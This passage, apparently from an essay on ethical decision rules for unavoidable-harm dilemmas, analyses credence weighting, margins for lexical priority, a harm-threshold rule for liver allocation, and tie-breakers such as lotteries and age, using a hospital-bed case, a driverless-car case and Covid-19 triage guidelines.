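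$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_t c(t)\,\mathbb{E}\left[W_t(a)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of permitted options, $c(t)$ is the credence in theory $t$, and $W_t(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ under that theory. Because the theories' scores are in different units, Hughes and Nguyen suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 for its worst permitted option to 1 for its best. They wrote about language models that must choose, for example, between a blunt and a gentle way of telling a patient the prognosis, but the same calculation works for the bed case. The table combines a theory that maximises life-years with one that puts the sickest first.

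| Patient | Life-years | Sickest first | Total at 90% and 10% credence | Total at 70% and 30% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A comes first if the designer is 90% confident in the life-years theory, but B comes first at any confidence between about 29% and 74%, even though neither theory ranks B first. This result is attractive because people who disagree about the theories could still agree on B.

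However, the rescaling can make the choice between two patients depend on whether a third is included. Suppose the credence in life-years is 60%. With all three patients in the table, B scores 0.73 and A scores 0.60. If another hospital takes C, A is the better of the remaining two on life-years and B on urgency, so A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40. The bed now goes to A instead of B, even though C was not going to get it anyway. A fixed scale for all cases would prevent this, but choosing the scale would amount to choosing a weight.

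It's also unclear what evidence could show that someone's credence should be 75% rather than 73%. Hughes and Nguyen recommend that when small changes in the credences reverse the result, the system should stop looking for a single best option. It should check that each option meets a minimum standard on every value, disclose that no option is clearly best, and either offer a short list or escalate the decision. Credence weighting is therefore more useful as a check than as a way to choose. If the same option wins over a wide range of credences, the designer can be fairly confident that the choice doesn't depend on a particular theory.

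Ranking the rules is the best basis for the bounded rule because it keeps constraints above benefit. Adding up expected harm is still useful within the benefit level, where everyone's expected harm has the same unit.

### Why exact priority needs a margin

A rulebook that puts all its rules in a single order follows lexical priority, meaning that a lower rule counts only when options tie exactly on the rules above it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the software stores six decimal places, two unrelated scores match about once in a million comparisons, so the lower rules almost never affect the choice.

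A more serious problem is that a tiny difference in a higher priority can outweigh a large difference in a lower one. Suppose, in a variation on the car case, that hitting the barrier has a 0.2% chance of killing the bystander with debris, while braking in the lane has a 0.1% chance of the car skidding into him. Under a strict rule that puts uninvolved people first, the car would brake in the lane to reduce the bystander's risk by 0.001, even though this would add 0.04 expected deaths among the others.

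Giving the top rule a large weight does not guarantee its priority. If the bystander's risk counts a thousand times as much as other risks, a big enough benefit elsewhere can still outweigh it. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1954 proof by the economist Gérard Debreu that no single number can represent a lexical order over two continuous quantities. If every pair of scores $(x, y)$ had one overall number, then for each value of $x$, the pairs $(x, 0)$ and $(x, 1)$ would need different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of $x$ could not overlap, because any difference in $x$ outranks any difference in $y$. But there are uncountably many values of $x$, and a line has room for only countably many separate gaps.

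A margin solves the practical problem by treating two options as equal on a rule if their scores differ by less than a stated amount. The choice then depends on the next rule. With a margin of 0.01 on the bystander's risk, the lane and the barrier are equal on the top rule, so the choice between them depends on expected deaths. For unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 makes almost 10% of pairs equal instead of one in a million.

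Penlington and colleagues used a margin to compare two planners in 150 scenes from Waymo's driving data. One planner dealt with the five rules one at a time, starting with the most important. The other combined them in one weighted sum and gradually shrank the weights of the less important rules as it searched. With a margin of 0.001 per rule, the planners tied in 117 scenes, mostly because both obeyed all the rules. Without the margin, a difference of less than a thousandth could have decided those scenes. The researchers also tested 15 versions of a scene in which another vehicle cuts in and brakes for a traffic jam. The planner that took the rules one at a time got stuck behind the jam in all 15, while the other moved into the free lane in 14 and did better overall in 13. So even when the rules are ranked correctly, a poor search can miss the best option.

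Their margin was a fixed number chosen for convenience. A margin for unavoidable-harm dilemmas should depend on how accurate the estimates are.

### A harm threshold for donor livers

Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes a rule with such a margin. (This is Yan Jun Lin of Cornell University, not the Lin who wrote about crash-optimization.) American hospitals rank patients for livers mainly by an urgency score called MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. Lin's rule, called harm-threshold utilitarianism, starts with benefit instead. One candidate beats another only if the probability of a larger benefit is above 95%:

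$$P(U_i > U_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) > 0.95$$

Here $U_i$ is the benefit to patient $i$, $\mu_i$ is its estimate and $\sigma_i$ is the estimate's standard deviation. $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, assuming normally distributed errors. If no candidate beats all the others, the top candidates are tied and the rule moves on to urgency. Among them, it picks the candidate whose transplant would leave the fewest other patients with a short-term risk of death of 0.30 or more. If several are still tied, it picks the one with the highest $\mu_i - 1.645\sigma_i$, a cautious estimate that counts against patients whose benefit is uncertain.

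In the bed case, A's estimated gain is one year more than B's, and both estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The gap is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ standard deviations of the difference, so the probability that A would really gain more is 76%. That is below 95%, so A and B are tied. C ranks below both, because the probability of gaining more than C is 99.8% for A and 98.3% for B. Giving A the bed leaves B and C above the risk threshold, at 0.45 and 0.60, while giving it to B leaves only C above it. B therefore gets the bed under this rule, unlike under the two simpler rules in the first section.

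If there is only one liver or bed and $n$ patients are above the risk threshold, treating one of them leaves $n-1$ above it, and treating anyone else leaves $n$. The second step therefore only prefers tied patients above the threshold to tied patients below it. It treats risks of 0.31 and 0.95 the same, but always ranks a tied patient at 0.31 ahead of one at 0.29.

The last step also uses the kind of comparison that the first step rules out. Suppose A's short-term risk were 0.50 instead of 0.10, so that A and B were both above the threshold. The cautious estimates are 6.4 years for A and 5.4 for B, so A would get the bed because of the same one-year gap that was too unreliable to use under the first step. A designer who believes the gap is too small to act on should use a different kind of tie-breaker.

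A different problem arises when the estimates are very precise. According to Lin, the harm threshold prevents the rule from passing over a patient in grave danger unless the gain for someone else is both meaningful and well supported, but the formula tests only whether the gain is well supported. If each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.1 years, a lead of about 12 weeks would decide the choice regardless of urgency, even if the other patient had a 90% risk of dying soon. The rule therefore also needs a minimum meaningful difference, which doctors could set in weeks or months of life.

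### What the simulation supports

Lin tested the rule on American transplant records from 2002 to 2025. In each of 2,000 simulated offers, ten compatible candidates competed for one liver. Recipients chosen by the rule lived about three months longer in the first five years after the transplant than those chosen by MELD.

That figure leaves out the patients who did not get the liver. The rule's definition refers to how much a patient gains from the transplant, but the simulation ranked candidates by how long they would survive after it. A fairly healthy candidate might live for years without a new liver, while a very ill one might die within weeks. Giving the liver to the healthier candidate can increase recipients' average survival while reducing the total years lived by all candidates. For this reason, the British score from the previous section subtracts survival without a transplant.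 Lin's result therefore does not show that the rule would save more years of life overall.

Lin also concludes that the safeguards do not make allocation less efficient, but a comparison with MELD cannot establish this, because MELD isn't designed to maximise survival after the transplant. The other tests suggest that the safeguards do reduce efficiency. When Lin varied the risk threshold between 0.10 and 0.70, higher thresholds, which protect fewer patients, gave larger survival gains. In the bed case, protecting B also gives up an expected year of life compared with choosing A. That may be justified, but anyone who proposes the rule should say how much expected benefit it loses.

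The predictions separated patients well only at the extremes. About 85% of the tenth of patients with the best predicted survival lived five years, compared with just over 60% of the tenth with the worst, but neighbouring groups overlapped. The simulation also left out geography, the timing of offers and the exceptions that move some patients up the American list. Lin presents the work as a proof of concept and says further research should check for unequal effects by race, sex and diagnosis.

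To rank everyone in the registry at once, Lin used a shortcut that sorts patients by the number of others left above the threshold, and then by cautious benefit. Lin describes the shortcut as consistent with the rule, but it drops the 95% test and puts urgency first. If only A and C needed the bed, the rule would give it to A, who would almost certainly gain more. The shortcut would give it to C, because that leaves nobody above the threshold. The close agreement that Lin found between the cohort ranking and MELD, a rank correlation of 0.857, is therefore evidence only about the shortcut. Some agreement is expected, since the shortcut and MELD both put urgent patients first. The simulated offers followed the rule's own steps, so the three-month figure does not depend on the shortcut.

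### The car case and the level of confidence

In the car case, the lane has 0.04 more expected deaths than the barrier, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The probability that the barrier is really less harmful is:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.16 - 0.12}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.57) \approx 71\%$$

The two options are therefore tied. To separate them at 95% confidence, the gap would have to be about 0.12, or the standard errors would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.017. Even for the pavement, which the constraint has removed, the confidence that it was better than the lane would have been only 80%. A car with estimates this rough would rarely find a clear winner, so it would make most of its decisions by tie-breaker.

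Utilitarians object that this wastes information. They argue that the car should choose the barrier if it is more likely than not to be the less harmful option. Choosing by coin toss instead would add 0.02 expected deaths per dilemma, or one death in every 50 dilemmas. In the bed case, a coin toss between A and B would lose half a year of life on average. The 95% standard comes from science, where researchers who are unsure can withhold their conclusion and collect more data, but nobody can withhold the decision in a dilemma.

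Defenders of the tie test can answer that the person who loses deserves a better reason than a slight lead in a rough estimate. The estimates may also be biased, and if they always err against the same group, that group will lose one close decision after another. Both points support having a tie test, but neither supports 95% in particular. The level should depend on how much benefit the designer is willing to give up for what the tie-breaker protects. In the bed case, it affects the result as follows:

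| Confidence required | Gap needed (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | A beats B and C |
| 90% | 1.81 | A and B tied, C behind both |
| 95% | 2.33 | A and B tied, C behind both |
| 99% | 3.29 | A tied with B, B tied with C, A ahead of C |

The formula assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which they often are not. If the car has misjudged its own speed, it will underestimate the harm on both paths or overestimate it on both. Shared errors partly cancel when the car compares the paths. If the correlation between the errors in the two estimates were 0.9, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.071 to 0.022, and the car could be 96% confident that the barrier was better. The tie would disappear without any change in the expected deaths or their standard errors. Engineers therefore need to estimate the error in the difference directly, for example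 by running both paths through the simulator many times with the same range of possible speeds.

The standard deviation must also measure how far the estimated averages may be off, because a rule applies to many patients over time. Doctors might know almost exactly how much patients like A gain on average, even though individual patients gain far more or less. If the designer used that individual variation instead, and it had a standard deviation of five years, the gap needed at 95% would be 11.6 years, and A, B and C would be tied however many records the hospital collected.

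### Near-ties do not add up

Unlike exact equality, ties within a margin are not transitive, so a first patient can tie with a second, and the second with a third, without the first and third being tied. For example, three new patients, D, E and F, have expected gains of 8, 6 and 4 years, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 95% confidence, one patient must be ahead by at least about 2.33 years to beat another. D and E are tied, as are E and F, because each pair is only two years apart. But D is four years ahead of F, so D beats F.

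The psychologist Duncan Luce analysed this pattern in 1956, using a series of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between one cup and the next, but anyone can tell the first from the last.

Suppose F is the most urgent, then E, then D, and the more urgent patient wins every tie. Software that compares patients in pairs can then give the bed to any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first.

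| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | E, on urgency | E and F | F, on urgency |
| E and F | F, on urgency | D and F | D, on benefit |
| D and F | D, on benefit | D and E | E, on urgency |

A hospital could hardly justify to E's family that E lost because the computer read the list from the top. Lin defines the top candidates as tied but doesn't specify who belongs to that group. F is tied with E, so F joins the group and wins on urgency if a tie with any one member is enough, but is excluded if F must also be tied with D.

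The bounded rule can avoid this by first comparing every pair and keeping each option that no other option clearly beats. It then applies the tie-breaker once to the whole group. Here the group is D and E, and E wins on urgency whatever the order of the list. The group is never empty, because nothing can clearly beat the option with the highest estimate.

Odd results are still possible. If D moves to another hospital, nobody clearly beats F any more, so F returns to the group and wins on urgency. Whether E or F gets the bed therefore depends on whether D is there, even though D doesn't get it in either case. Any rule that uses a margin on benefit and then a different tie-breaker can have this problem. Designers should look for such cases when they test the rule and explain them in advance, since the patients affected will probably think something went wrong.

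### Coarse categories

Designers can make ties transitive again by sorting estimates into fixed categories. Two patients are then tied if they are in the same category, and there are no chains like the one from D to F. However, the boundaries between categories are arbitrary. With categories of 3 to 6 and 6 to 9 years, A and B are tied and C is behind, as before. But a patient who would gain 5.9 years loses to one who would gain 6.1, a difference that no doctor could detect. Patients who would gain 6.1 and 8.9 years are tied, even though the gap between them is large enough to pass the 95% test. Similarly, if a car's software classed any option above 0.15 expected deaths as "high risk", it would rank the barrier above the lane with only 71% confidence that the barrier is better.

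Categories also create more ties, especially when there are few of them. MELD scores in Lin's data are whole numbers from 6 to 40, so many patients share a score. If ten patients compete and each of the 35 scores is equally likely, the chance that two or more tie for the highest score is about 14%. If a triage tool instead sorts the ten patients into four equally likely categories, the chance of a tie for the highest category is 81%, so the tie-breaker decides most cases.

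## Choosing between tied options

At 95% confidence, the estimates show no clear difference between the lane and the barrier, or between patient A and patient B. The system must still choose where the car goes and which patient gets the bed. A designer can use four kinds of tie-breaker: saving the larger number of people, drawing lots, applying a secondary consideration such as age, or keeping to the default action.

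In the bed case, every option treats one person, so the number treated cannot break the tie. A draw would give A and B an even chance, and choosing by urgency would put B first. The default might be to treat whoever arrived first. In the car case, saving the larger number would mean protecting the two pedestrians, and the default would probably be to brake in the lane.

The bounded rule accounts for the number of people at risk before any tie-breaking, because expected harm adds up everyone's risk. If one person will certainly die on one path and two on the other, the options are not tied under the rule. Some philosophers think they should be, because they deny that two deaths outweigh one. Their objection therefore applies to adding up the risks as well as to the choice of tie-breaker.

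### Whether the larger number should win

The American philosopher John Taurek made the best-known case against choosing by the number of people saved in his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?" He used Foot's example of a scarce drug that can save either one person or five. If the one is a friend of the drug's owner, most people think the owner may give the drug to the friend. But if the owner had signed a contract to supply the five, friendship would not excuse breaking it. Taurek argued that a duty to save the five would be just as hard to override. Since friendship is enough to justify saving the one, he concluded that there is no such duty, even when all six are strangers to the owner.

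Taurek said he would toss a coin to choose between strangers. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, reads this as a principle that everyone should follow, because only a coin gives each person an equal chance. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, thinks this is a common misreading. On his account, Taurek holds that a rescuer may save either group, and the coin is just Taurek's own way of showing equal concern. But the rescuer may not let anyone die needlessly, so saving only one of the five would be wrong.

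The philosopher Derek Parfit replied to Taurek in 1978: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Two other philosophers, Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, developed a similar thought into an argument about ties. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains it with three patients. Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan is ill, the rescuer must save him. If Bob is ill too, his need balances Alan's, and the rescuer may save either. If Christine then falls ill and the rescuer may still choose either side, her life seems to have made no difference to the decision. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that her claim must break the tie.

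Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who saves Bob must now save her too. He adds a fourth patient, Diane, who can share the medicine with Bob and Christine. Kamm and Scanlon would have saved Bob and Christine anyway, so Diane does not change their choice, but nobody accuses them of ignoring her.

Otsuka's objection is more damaging. Kamm and Scanlon wanted to justify saving the many without aggregation, by comparing people one at a time. *Numbers without aggregation* (Henning, 2023) summarises why Otsuka thinks they failed. Alan's claim ties with Bob's and also with Christine's, so neither comparison breaks the tie. Christine's claim can break it only if it is added to Bob's, which is aggregation. This is a problem for anyone who rejects aggregation, but much less of one for the bounded rule, which explicitly aggregates claims.

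Henning tries to justify saving the many in another way. He argues that people whose lives are at stake have a right to a say in the decision, and that a rescuer should give each of them as much influence as fairness allows. A theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 then picks out majority rule. For two options, it is the only voting method that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a definite result, even if that result is a tie.
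- Swapping the names of two voters changes nothing.
- It does not favour either option.
- If the vote is tied, one voter who changes sides breaks the tie.

If everyone votes to be saved, the larger group wins. If the people in danger would rather draw lots, Henning thinks the rescuer should do that. When nobody can ask them, the rescuer should go by what they would probably choose. But he limits the argument to saving people and excludes harming some to help more. It could therefore apply to a hospital that must choose between one patient who needs a ventilator for two weeks and two who need it for a week each, but it doesn't settle what a car should do when it will hit someone on either path.

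Muñoz doubts that equality can decide the matter. Majority rule treats voters equally, but so does a rule that gives everyone a veto, under which no group can outvote a single person. Taurek's view works like the veto. It meets May's second condition, which Muñoz thinks is the one that expresses equality, and breaks only the fourth. A two-thirds majority rule also treats voters equally, although one extra vote may not break a tie. The bounded rule is similar, since a small lead in expected benefit is not enough to win. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but he suspects that no argument from neutral premises can refute it.

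There may still be a practical reason not to build Taurek's view into software. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines a doctor with three pills and four people whose arms and legs are all paralysed. Each of the first three people would regain both arms from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth would regain one limb per pill, up to three. Suppose the doctor compares people one at a time and always prefers the larger individual gain. If all three pills are set aside for the fourth person, the doctor should move one to somebody who would regain two limbs from it. She should move the second and third pills for the same reason. But the fourth person would then regain three limbs if given all the pills back, while each of the others would lose only two, so by the same method the doctor should return them. A program that worked like this could loop forever.

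Another argument is meant to avoid this dispute. Saving the many is permissible whether or not Taurek is right, but saving the few is permissible only if he is. Anyone with the slightest doubt about his view should therefore save the many. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because one choice is at least as good in every case and better in some.

The argument works against saving the smaller group outright, but not against a lottery. On some views, everyone in danger is entitled to an equal chance, and saving the many without a draw would be wrong. Someone who takes those views seriously has no option that is acceptable under every theory. The argument is stronger when there is no time to toss a coin, because then the only choices are to save the many or the few. This exception doesn't help a car's designer, because a computer can draw a random number in far less time than the car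 takes to brake.

### What a lottery costs

A coin toss gives each group the same chance of being rescued. A weighted lottery gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, so a group of two has twice the chance of a single person. The table compares both methods with always saving the larger group, assuming that everyone who is not rescued dies.

| Policy | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the two | Expected survivors, one against two | Expected survivors, one against five |
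|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 33% | 67% | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| Save the many | 0% | 100% | 2 | 5 |

In 100 cases of one person against two, the coin would cost 50 lives compared with saving the many, and the weighted lottery would cost 33. As the larger group grows, the two lotteries move apart. Against a group of $n$ people, the expected losses are:

$$\text{coin: } \frac{n-1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted lottery: } \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

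Compared with always saving the larger group, flipping a coin loses more expected lives as that group grows, without limit. A weighted lottery always loses less than one expected life, however large the group, and still gives the person on the other side some chance. This makes the lottery the more attractive compromise for people drawn to Taurek's view.

Scanlon rejects even the weighted lottery. Doggett quotes him arguing that counting the one person's claim in full is already fair to that person, so there is no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck". That is convincing when the count gives a clear answer, but the case for drawing lots is much stronger when it doesn't. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, cite John Broome's idea that a chance of getting something is a partial substitute for getting it. A draw also stops whoever decides from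 favouring one patient out of prejudice, which gives utilitarians a reason to use it too.

The bounded rule avoids the large losses in the table because it uses a lottery only when the main criteria do not settle the choice. A coin toss between A and B gives up half a year of expected life, which is a real loss but much smaller than the loss from tossing a coin between one life and five.

### Benefits too small to break a tie

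Suppose a rescuer can save either of two people, and saving the second would also let the rescuer cure someone else's sore throat. Adding up the benefits favours saving the second person. Kamm, who invented the case, thought that a sore throat should not decide who lives. Many people agree and would toss a coin.

In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé offer an explanation of this judgement. Without the sore throat, both people would be entitled to a fair draw, giving each a 50% chance of living. Letting the sore throat decide takes that chance from one of them. A benefit may therefore break the tie only if it is serious enough to weigh against that chance, and curing sore throats is not serious enough, however many are cured.

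This fits a wider view called limited aggregation, on which smaller harms can together outweigh a large one only if each is serious enough compared with it. For example, many people would prevent 1,000 cases of full-body paralysis instead of one death. But they would not leave a man to suffer agonising electric shocks so that viewers could watch the end of a World Cup final, however many viewers there were. Kamm thinks some harms fall between these two kinds. No number of people each losing the use of one leg could outweigh a death, in her view, but preventing one such loss could break a tie between saving one person's life and saving another's. The 50% test explains how this is possible, because a benefit can be too small to compare with saving a life but large enough to compare with a 50% chance of saving one.

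Theories of limited aggregation can give strange results when the same harms occur on both sides. Bourguignon and Mossé compare one person facing death with 1,001 people facing a mild illness. Most such theories favor saving the one. Now add ten people with a severe illness to each side, and suppose that ten severe illnesses balance one death and 1,000 mild illnesses balance ten severe ones. On some theories, the mild illnesses now count because they are close enough to the severe ones, and the larger group should be saved. The death cancels one set of severe illnesses and 1,000 mild illnesses cancel the other, so the one remaining mild illness would decide against the dying person. Bourguignon and Mossé point out that anyone who refuses to let a sore throat break a tie should refuse this as well. A designer can test software for this problem by adding identical patients to both sides and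 checking that its choice does not change.

How serious a tie-breaker must be also depends on the size of the risk of death. In the sore-throat case, a coin toss gives each person a 50% chance of survival. In the car case, a coin toss between the lane and the barrier would lower the passenger's risk of death to 6%, from 12% if the car always hit the barrier. By the same reasoning, a tie-breaker has to outweigh only those six percentage points. A scratched door would not be enough, but a broken leg might be. A designer who wants lesser injuries to break ties should therefore set a minimum severity, and lower it as the risks of death get smaller.

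Ties between many people are more controversial. If a hospital can treat only one of 1,000 patients, a fair draw gives each a 0.1% chance. One view is that such a small chance gives a patient only a weak claim, so a minor benefit, such as curing a sore throat, could decide who is treated. Another is that everyone is entitled to a fair draw, however small their chance, so letting the minor benefit decide would wrong 999 people instead of one, as in a tie between two. Bourguignon and Mossé do not choose between these views.

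### Factors that count only in a tie

Some proposals break ties with a secondary consideration instead of a random draw. In one that Jølstad and Gustavsson discuss, medical need and waiting time decide who gets a liver, and if two patients are equal on both, the one who is less responsible for their illness comes first. An Australian pandemic guideline sorted patients into high and low priority. Within the high-priority group, it suggested favouring people who had been disadvantaged in the past and people who worked in medicine.

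Jølstad and Gustavsson raise two problems with using a factor only to break ties. If the factor matters morally, it is hard to see why it should matter only in a tie. And if any other difference outweighs it, it is hard to see how it could outweigh the reasons for a lottery, which are strongest when nothing else separates the patients.

Committees usually include such a factor out of caution. A committee may suspect that age is relevant but worry about discriminating against old people, so it gives age a very small role. But in a tie, age alone decides the outcome, and the Australian categories were broad enough to make ties common.

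In the bed case, if being a nurse breaks ties, this supposedly minor factor can outweigh any lead shorter than the 2.33 years needed at 95% confidence. The hospital could instead add half a year to a nurse's expected gain. If B is a nurse, her total becomes 7.5 years compared with A's 8, so the two are still tied and draw lots. This bonus gives the job the small influence the committee intended, while the tie-breaker makes it worth up to four and a half times as much.

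A pragmatic reply is that people can value factors like age or responsibility only very roughly, so using them only to break ties limits the damage if the values are wrong. Jølstad and Gustavsson answer that leaving out a factor that matters also leads to wrong decisions, and that the pragmatic benefit would still have to outweigh the reasons for a lottery. They propose including every factor that matters among the main criteria, with a small weight if necessary, and settling the remaining ties by lottery. A lottery also works when two patients are equal on the secondary factor too, for instance because both are nurses. Without one, the hospital would need a third factor, then a fourth, each less important than the last.

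Their argument also applies to urgency, which gave the bed to B under Lin's harm-threshold rule. C is in more danger than B, but C's danger counted for nothing because C had already lost on expected gain. Somebody would have to explain to C's family why urgency mattered for B and not for C. The best explanation is that urgency should outweigh an uncertain lead of one year but not a reliable one of four. If so, the hospital can say how many years it thinks urgency is worth. Let a patient who would certainly die soon without the bed receive a bonus of $w$ years, and give the others a share of it in proportion to their risk:

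$$A: 8 + 0.10w \qquad B: 7 + 0.45w \qquad C: 4 + 0.60w$$

B has the highest total whenever $w$ is between about 3 and 20 years, but it never leads both of the others by 2.33 years. Even with urgency among the main criteria, a strict test would therefore leave B tied with at least one of them, and the hospital would have to draw lots.

A factor used only to break ties must still meet the constraints. If the law forbids a car to weigh people by age, it forbids this in a tie as well. In *COVID-19*, dos Santos, Martins and colleagues (2020) report a similar objection to using age in triage, that a criterion people regard as discriminatory cannot become acceptable just because two patients are tied.

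### What the pandemic guidelines chose

Hospitals had to answer these questions in writing before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dos Santos and colleagues reviewed 15 published schemes for allocating ventilators or intensive care. Seven included a tie-breaker. Six of those used a lottery, alone or with other methods, four used order of arrival, two used a patient's stage of life, and one used a patient's usefulness to others in the emergency. Members of the public helped develop only two of the 15 schemes. According to Jølstad and Gustavsson, about half of 26 guidelines from American states had tie-breakers, and at least three American standards for ventilator shortages used age, on the grounds that younger people have not yet had the chance to live through all the stages of life.

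Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, describe how, under New York's 2015 guidelines, hospitals sort patients into colour codes by their chance of surviving the acute illness. The red group has first access to ventilators. If no clinical evidence separates several adults in that group, the hospital draws lots whenever a ventilator becomes free. It also draws lots if it has to take one away from somebody. The state rejected first come, first served because poorer patients may lack reliable transport, and some minority patients may delay seeking care because they distrust the health system. It also refused to give priority to health workers.

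New York's guidelines give age a narrow role. They forbid using advanced age to turn a patient down. But if an adult and a child need the same machine and have equal or nearly equal chances of survival, the triage officer may choose the child, defined as anyone aged 17 or under. Han and Koch attribute this exception to a strong public preference for protecting children. The exception clearly illustrates Jølstad and Gustavsson's first problem. If childhood deserves priority, the guidelines do not make clear why a slightly better prognosis for the adult should cancel it. The cut-off does limit the role of age, since a 30-year-old gets no advantage over a 70-year-old.

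A lottery within broad categories gives up more expected benefit than a lottery between patients whom the best available estimates cannot separate. New York, for example, uses an organ failure score in which lower is better, and an initial score below 7 is one way into the red group. Patients with scores of 2 and 6 can therefore both be in the red group, and the hospital would draw lots between them unless it used further clinical evidence.

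Hospitals seldom held these draws. One exception was a hospital system in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland that used a weighted lottery to allocate antibody treatment among more than 10,000 people. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of lotteries for treatment outside the United States.

### What the public thinks of lotteries

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a lottery. Between November 2020 and May 2021, they surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and only 500 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. A randomly chosen half read that the clinic would draw 500 names from a container. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 who would benefit most. Respondents then rated how appropriate their method was, from 0 to 100, without seeing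 the other one.

| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 countries | 37 | 61 |
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |

The committee scored higher in every country, although in India, China and Uganda the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Opinions about the lottery varied far more between countries than opinions about the committee did.

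The experiment did not cover ties, however. Its committee was described as knowing who would benefit most, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have made the committee's judgement sound more precise than it could be. Someone who prefers expert judgement might still accept a random draw when experts can find no difference.

An earlier study of Dutch students, which Thomas and colleagues describe, came closer to a real tie. In its scenario, two patients would die without treatment, and the hospital had one bed. Most students said the two were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin, and the rest picked a patient. Just 36% thought a coin toss would be fair. Some people seem to want a human to choose even when they can give no reason for the choice, so the dislike of lotteries does not come only from a belief that experts can do better.

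That preference is a weak reason to let a doctor pick, though an understandable one, because a choice without a reason leaves room for prejudice the doctor may not notice. Staff distress is a stronger concern. Jølstad and Gustavsson accept that literally flipping a coin over a patient's life could be hard on the people who have to do it, and that hospitals need to design the draw with this in mind. A tool that draws a number at a set time, away from the bedside, would spare a nurse from tossing the coin.

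### Lane or barrier

In the car case, choosing the barrier means fewer expected deaths but gives the passenger a 12% risk of dying, while staying in the lane gives each of the two pedestrians an 8% risk. Someone who compares people one at a time, as Taurek's followers might, would therefore keep the car in its lane to avoid the largest individual risk. Someone who accepts limited aggregation would probably choose the barrier, because an 8% risk of death is serious enough to count against a 12% risk, and two people face it.

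Neither ranking is reliable. The estimates give only 71% confidence that the barrier has the lower total. If the two pedestrians' risks share the same error, the standard error for each is 0.025, which gives about 76% confidence that the passenger's individual risk is the higher one. A rule of saving the larger number would select the barrier, but it mostly repeats the comparison of totals, which has just failed the test.

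A lottery can spread the risk in several ways:

| Policy | Risk to each pedestrian | Risk to the passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lane | 8% | 0% | 0.160 |
| Always the barrier | 0% | 12% | 0.120 |
| Coin toss | 4% | 6% | 0.140 |
| Weighted lottery, barrier two times in three | 2.7% | 8% | 0.133 |
| Lottery with equal risks, lane three times in five | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.144 |

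The lottery in the last row may be the fairest option, because everyone faces the same risk before the draw, and that risk is well below the 8% or 12% under a fixed choice. It would cause 0.024 more expected deaths than choosing the barrier, or about one extra death in 42 such dilemmas. But the car would have to calculate the lottery's odds from the same rough estimates that produced the tie. If the passenger's true risk were 8% instead of 12%, a lottery meant to equalize the risks would expose each pedestrian to 4.8% and the passenger to only 3.2%.

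Randomness also makes the car harder to predict. A pedestrian, or a cyclist near the barrier, has some chance of getting clear if they know that driverless cars brake in a straight line, but they have to guess if the car might go either way. Testing would also take more work, because engineers would need about 385 simulated runs of the same scenario to check that a car chooses the lane half the time, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. They could never check this on the road, where the same dilemma hardly ever happens twice.

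After a crash, a fixed rule lets investigators replay the sensor data and check whether the software makes the same choice again. With a lottery, the replay would differ from the crash about half the time unless the car had stored its random number, and investigators could mistake a steering fault for an unlucky draw. Even with a stored number, whoever decided that passengers in such cases should have a 50% chance of hitting the barrier owes the family the same explanation as the author of a fixed rule, although the manufacturer could truthfully say that nobody decided that this passenger should hit it.

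A lottery's main advantage is that it doesn't make the same group lose every time. If every car brakes in its lane, pedestrians bear all the risk in these ties, and people who cannot drive gain nothing in return. This is a serious objection to the default, but a last-second draw is a poor way to address it. A company can reduce the pedestrians' risk much more by making its cars slow down earlier near places where people cross. For a vehicle, a fixed and published tie-breaker therefore seems better than a lottery. A designer who values predictability most would choose the lane, which would mean one extra expected death in 25 such dilemmas if the estimates are right. A designer who finds that unacceptable can make the barrier the fixed tie-breaker instead, provided passengers know this before they get in.

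## Taking priorities from surveys, clinicians and language models

The bounded rule leaves someone to decide how much a serious injury counts relative to a death, how many years of expected gain a hospital should give up to treat a patient in greater danger, and whether a car should favour the pedestrians or the passenger when it cannot tell which path is less harmful. Engineers know no more about this than anyone else, so researchers have put such questions to the public, doctors and, more recently, language models.

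### Surveys about cars

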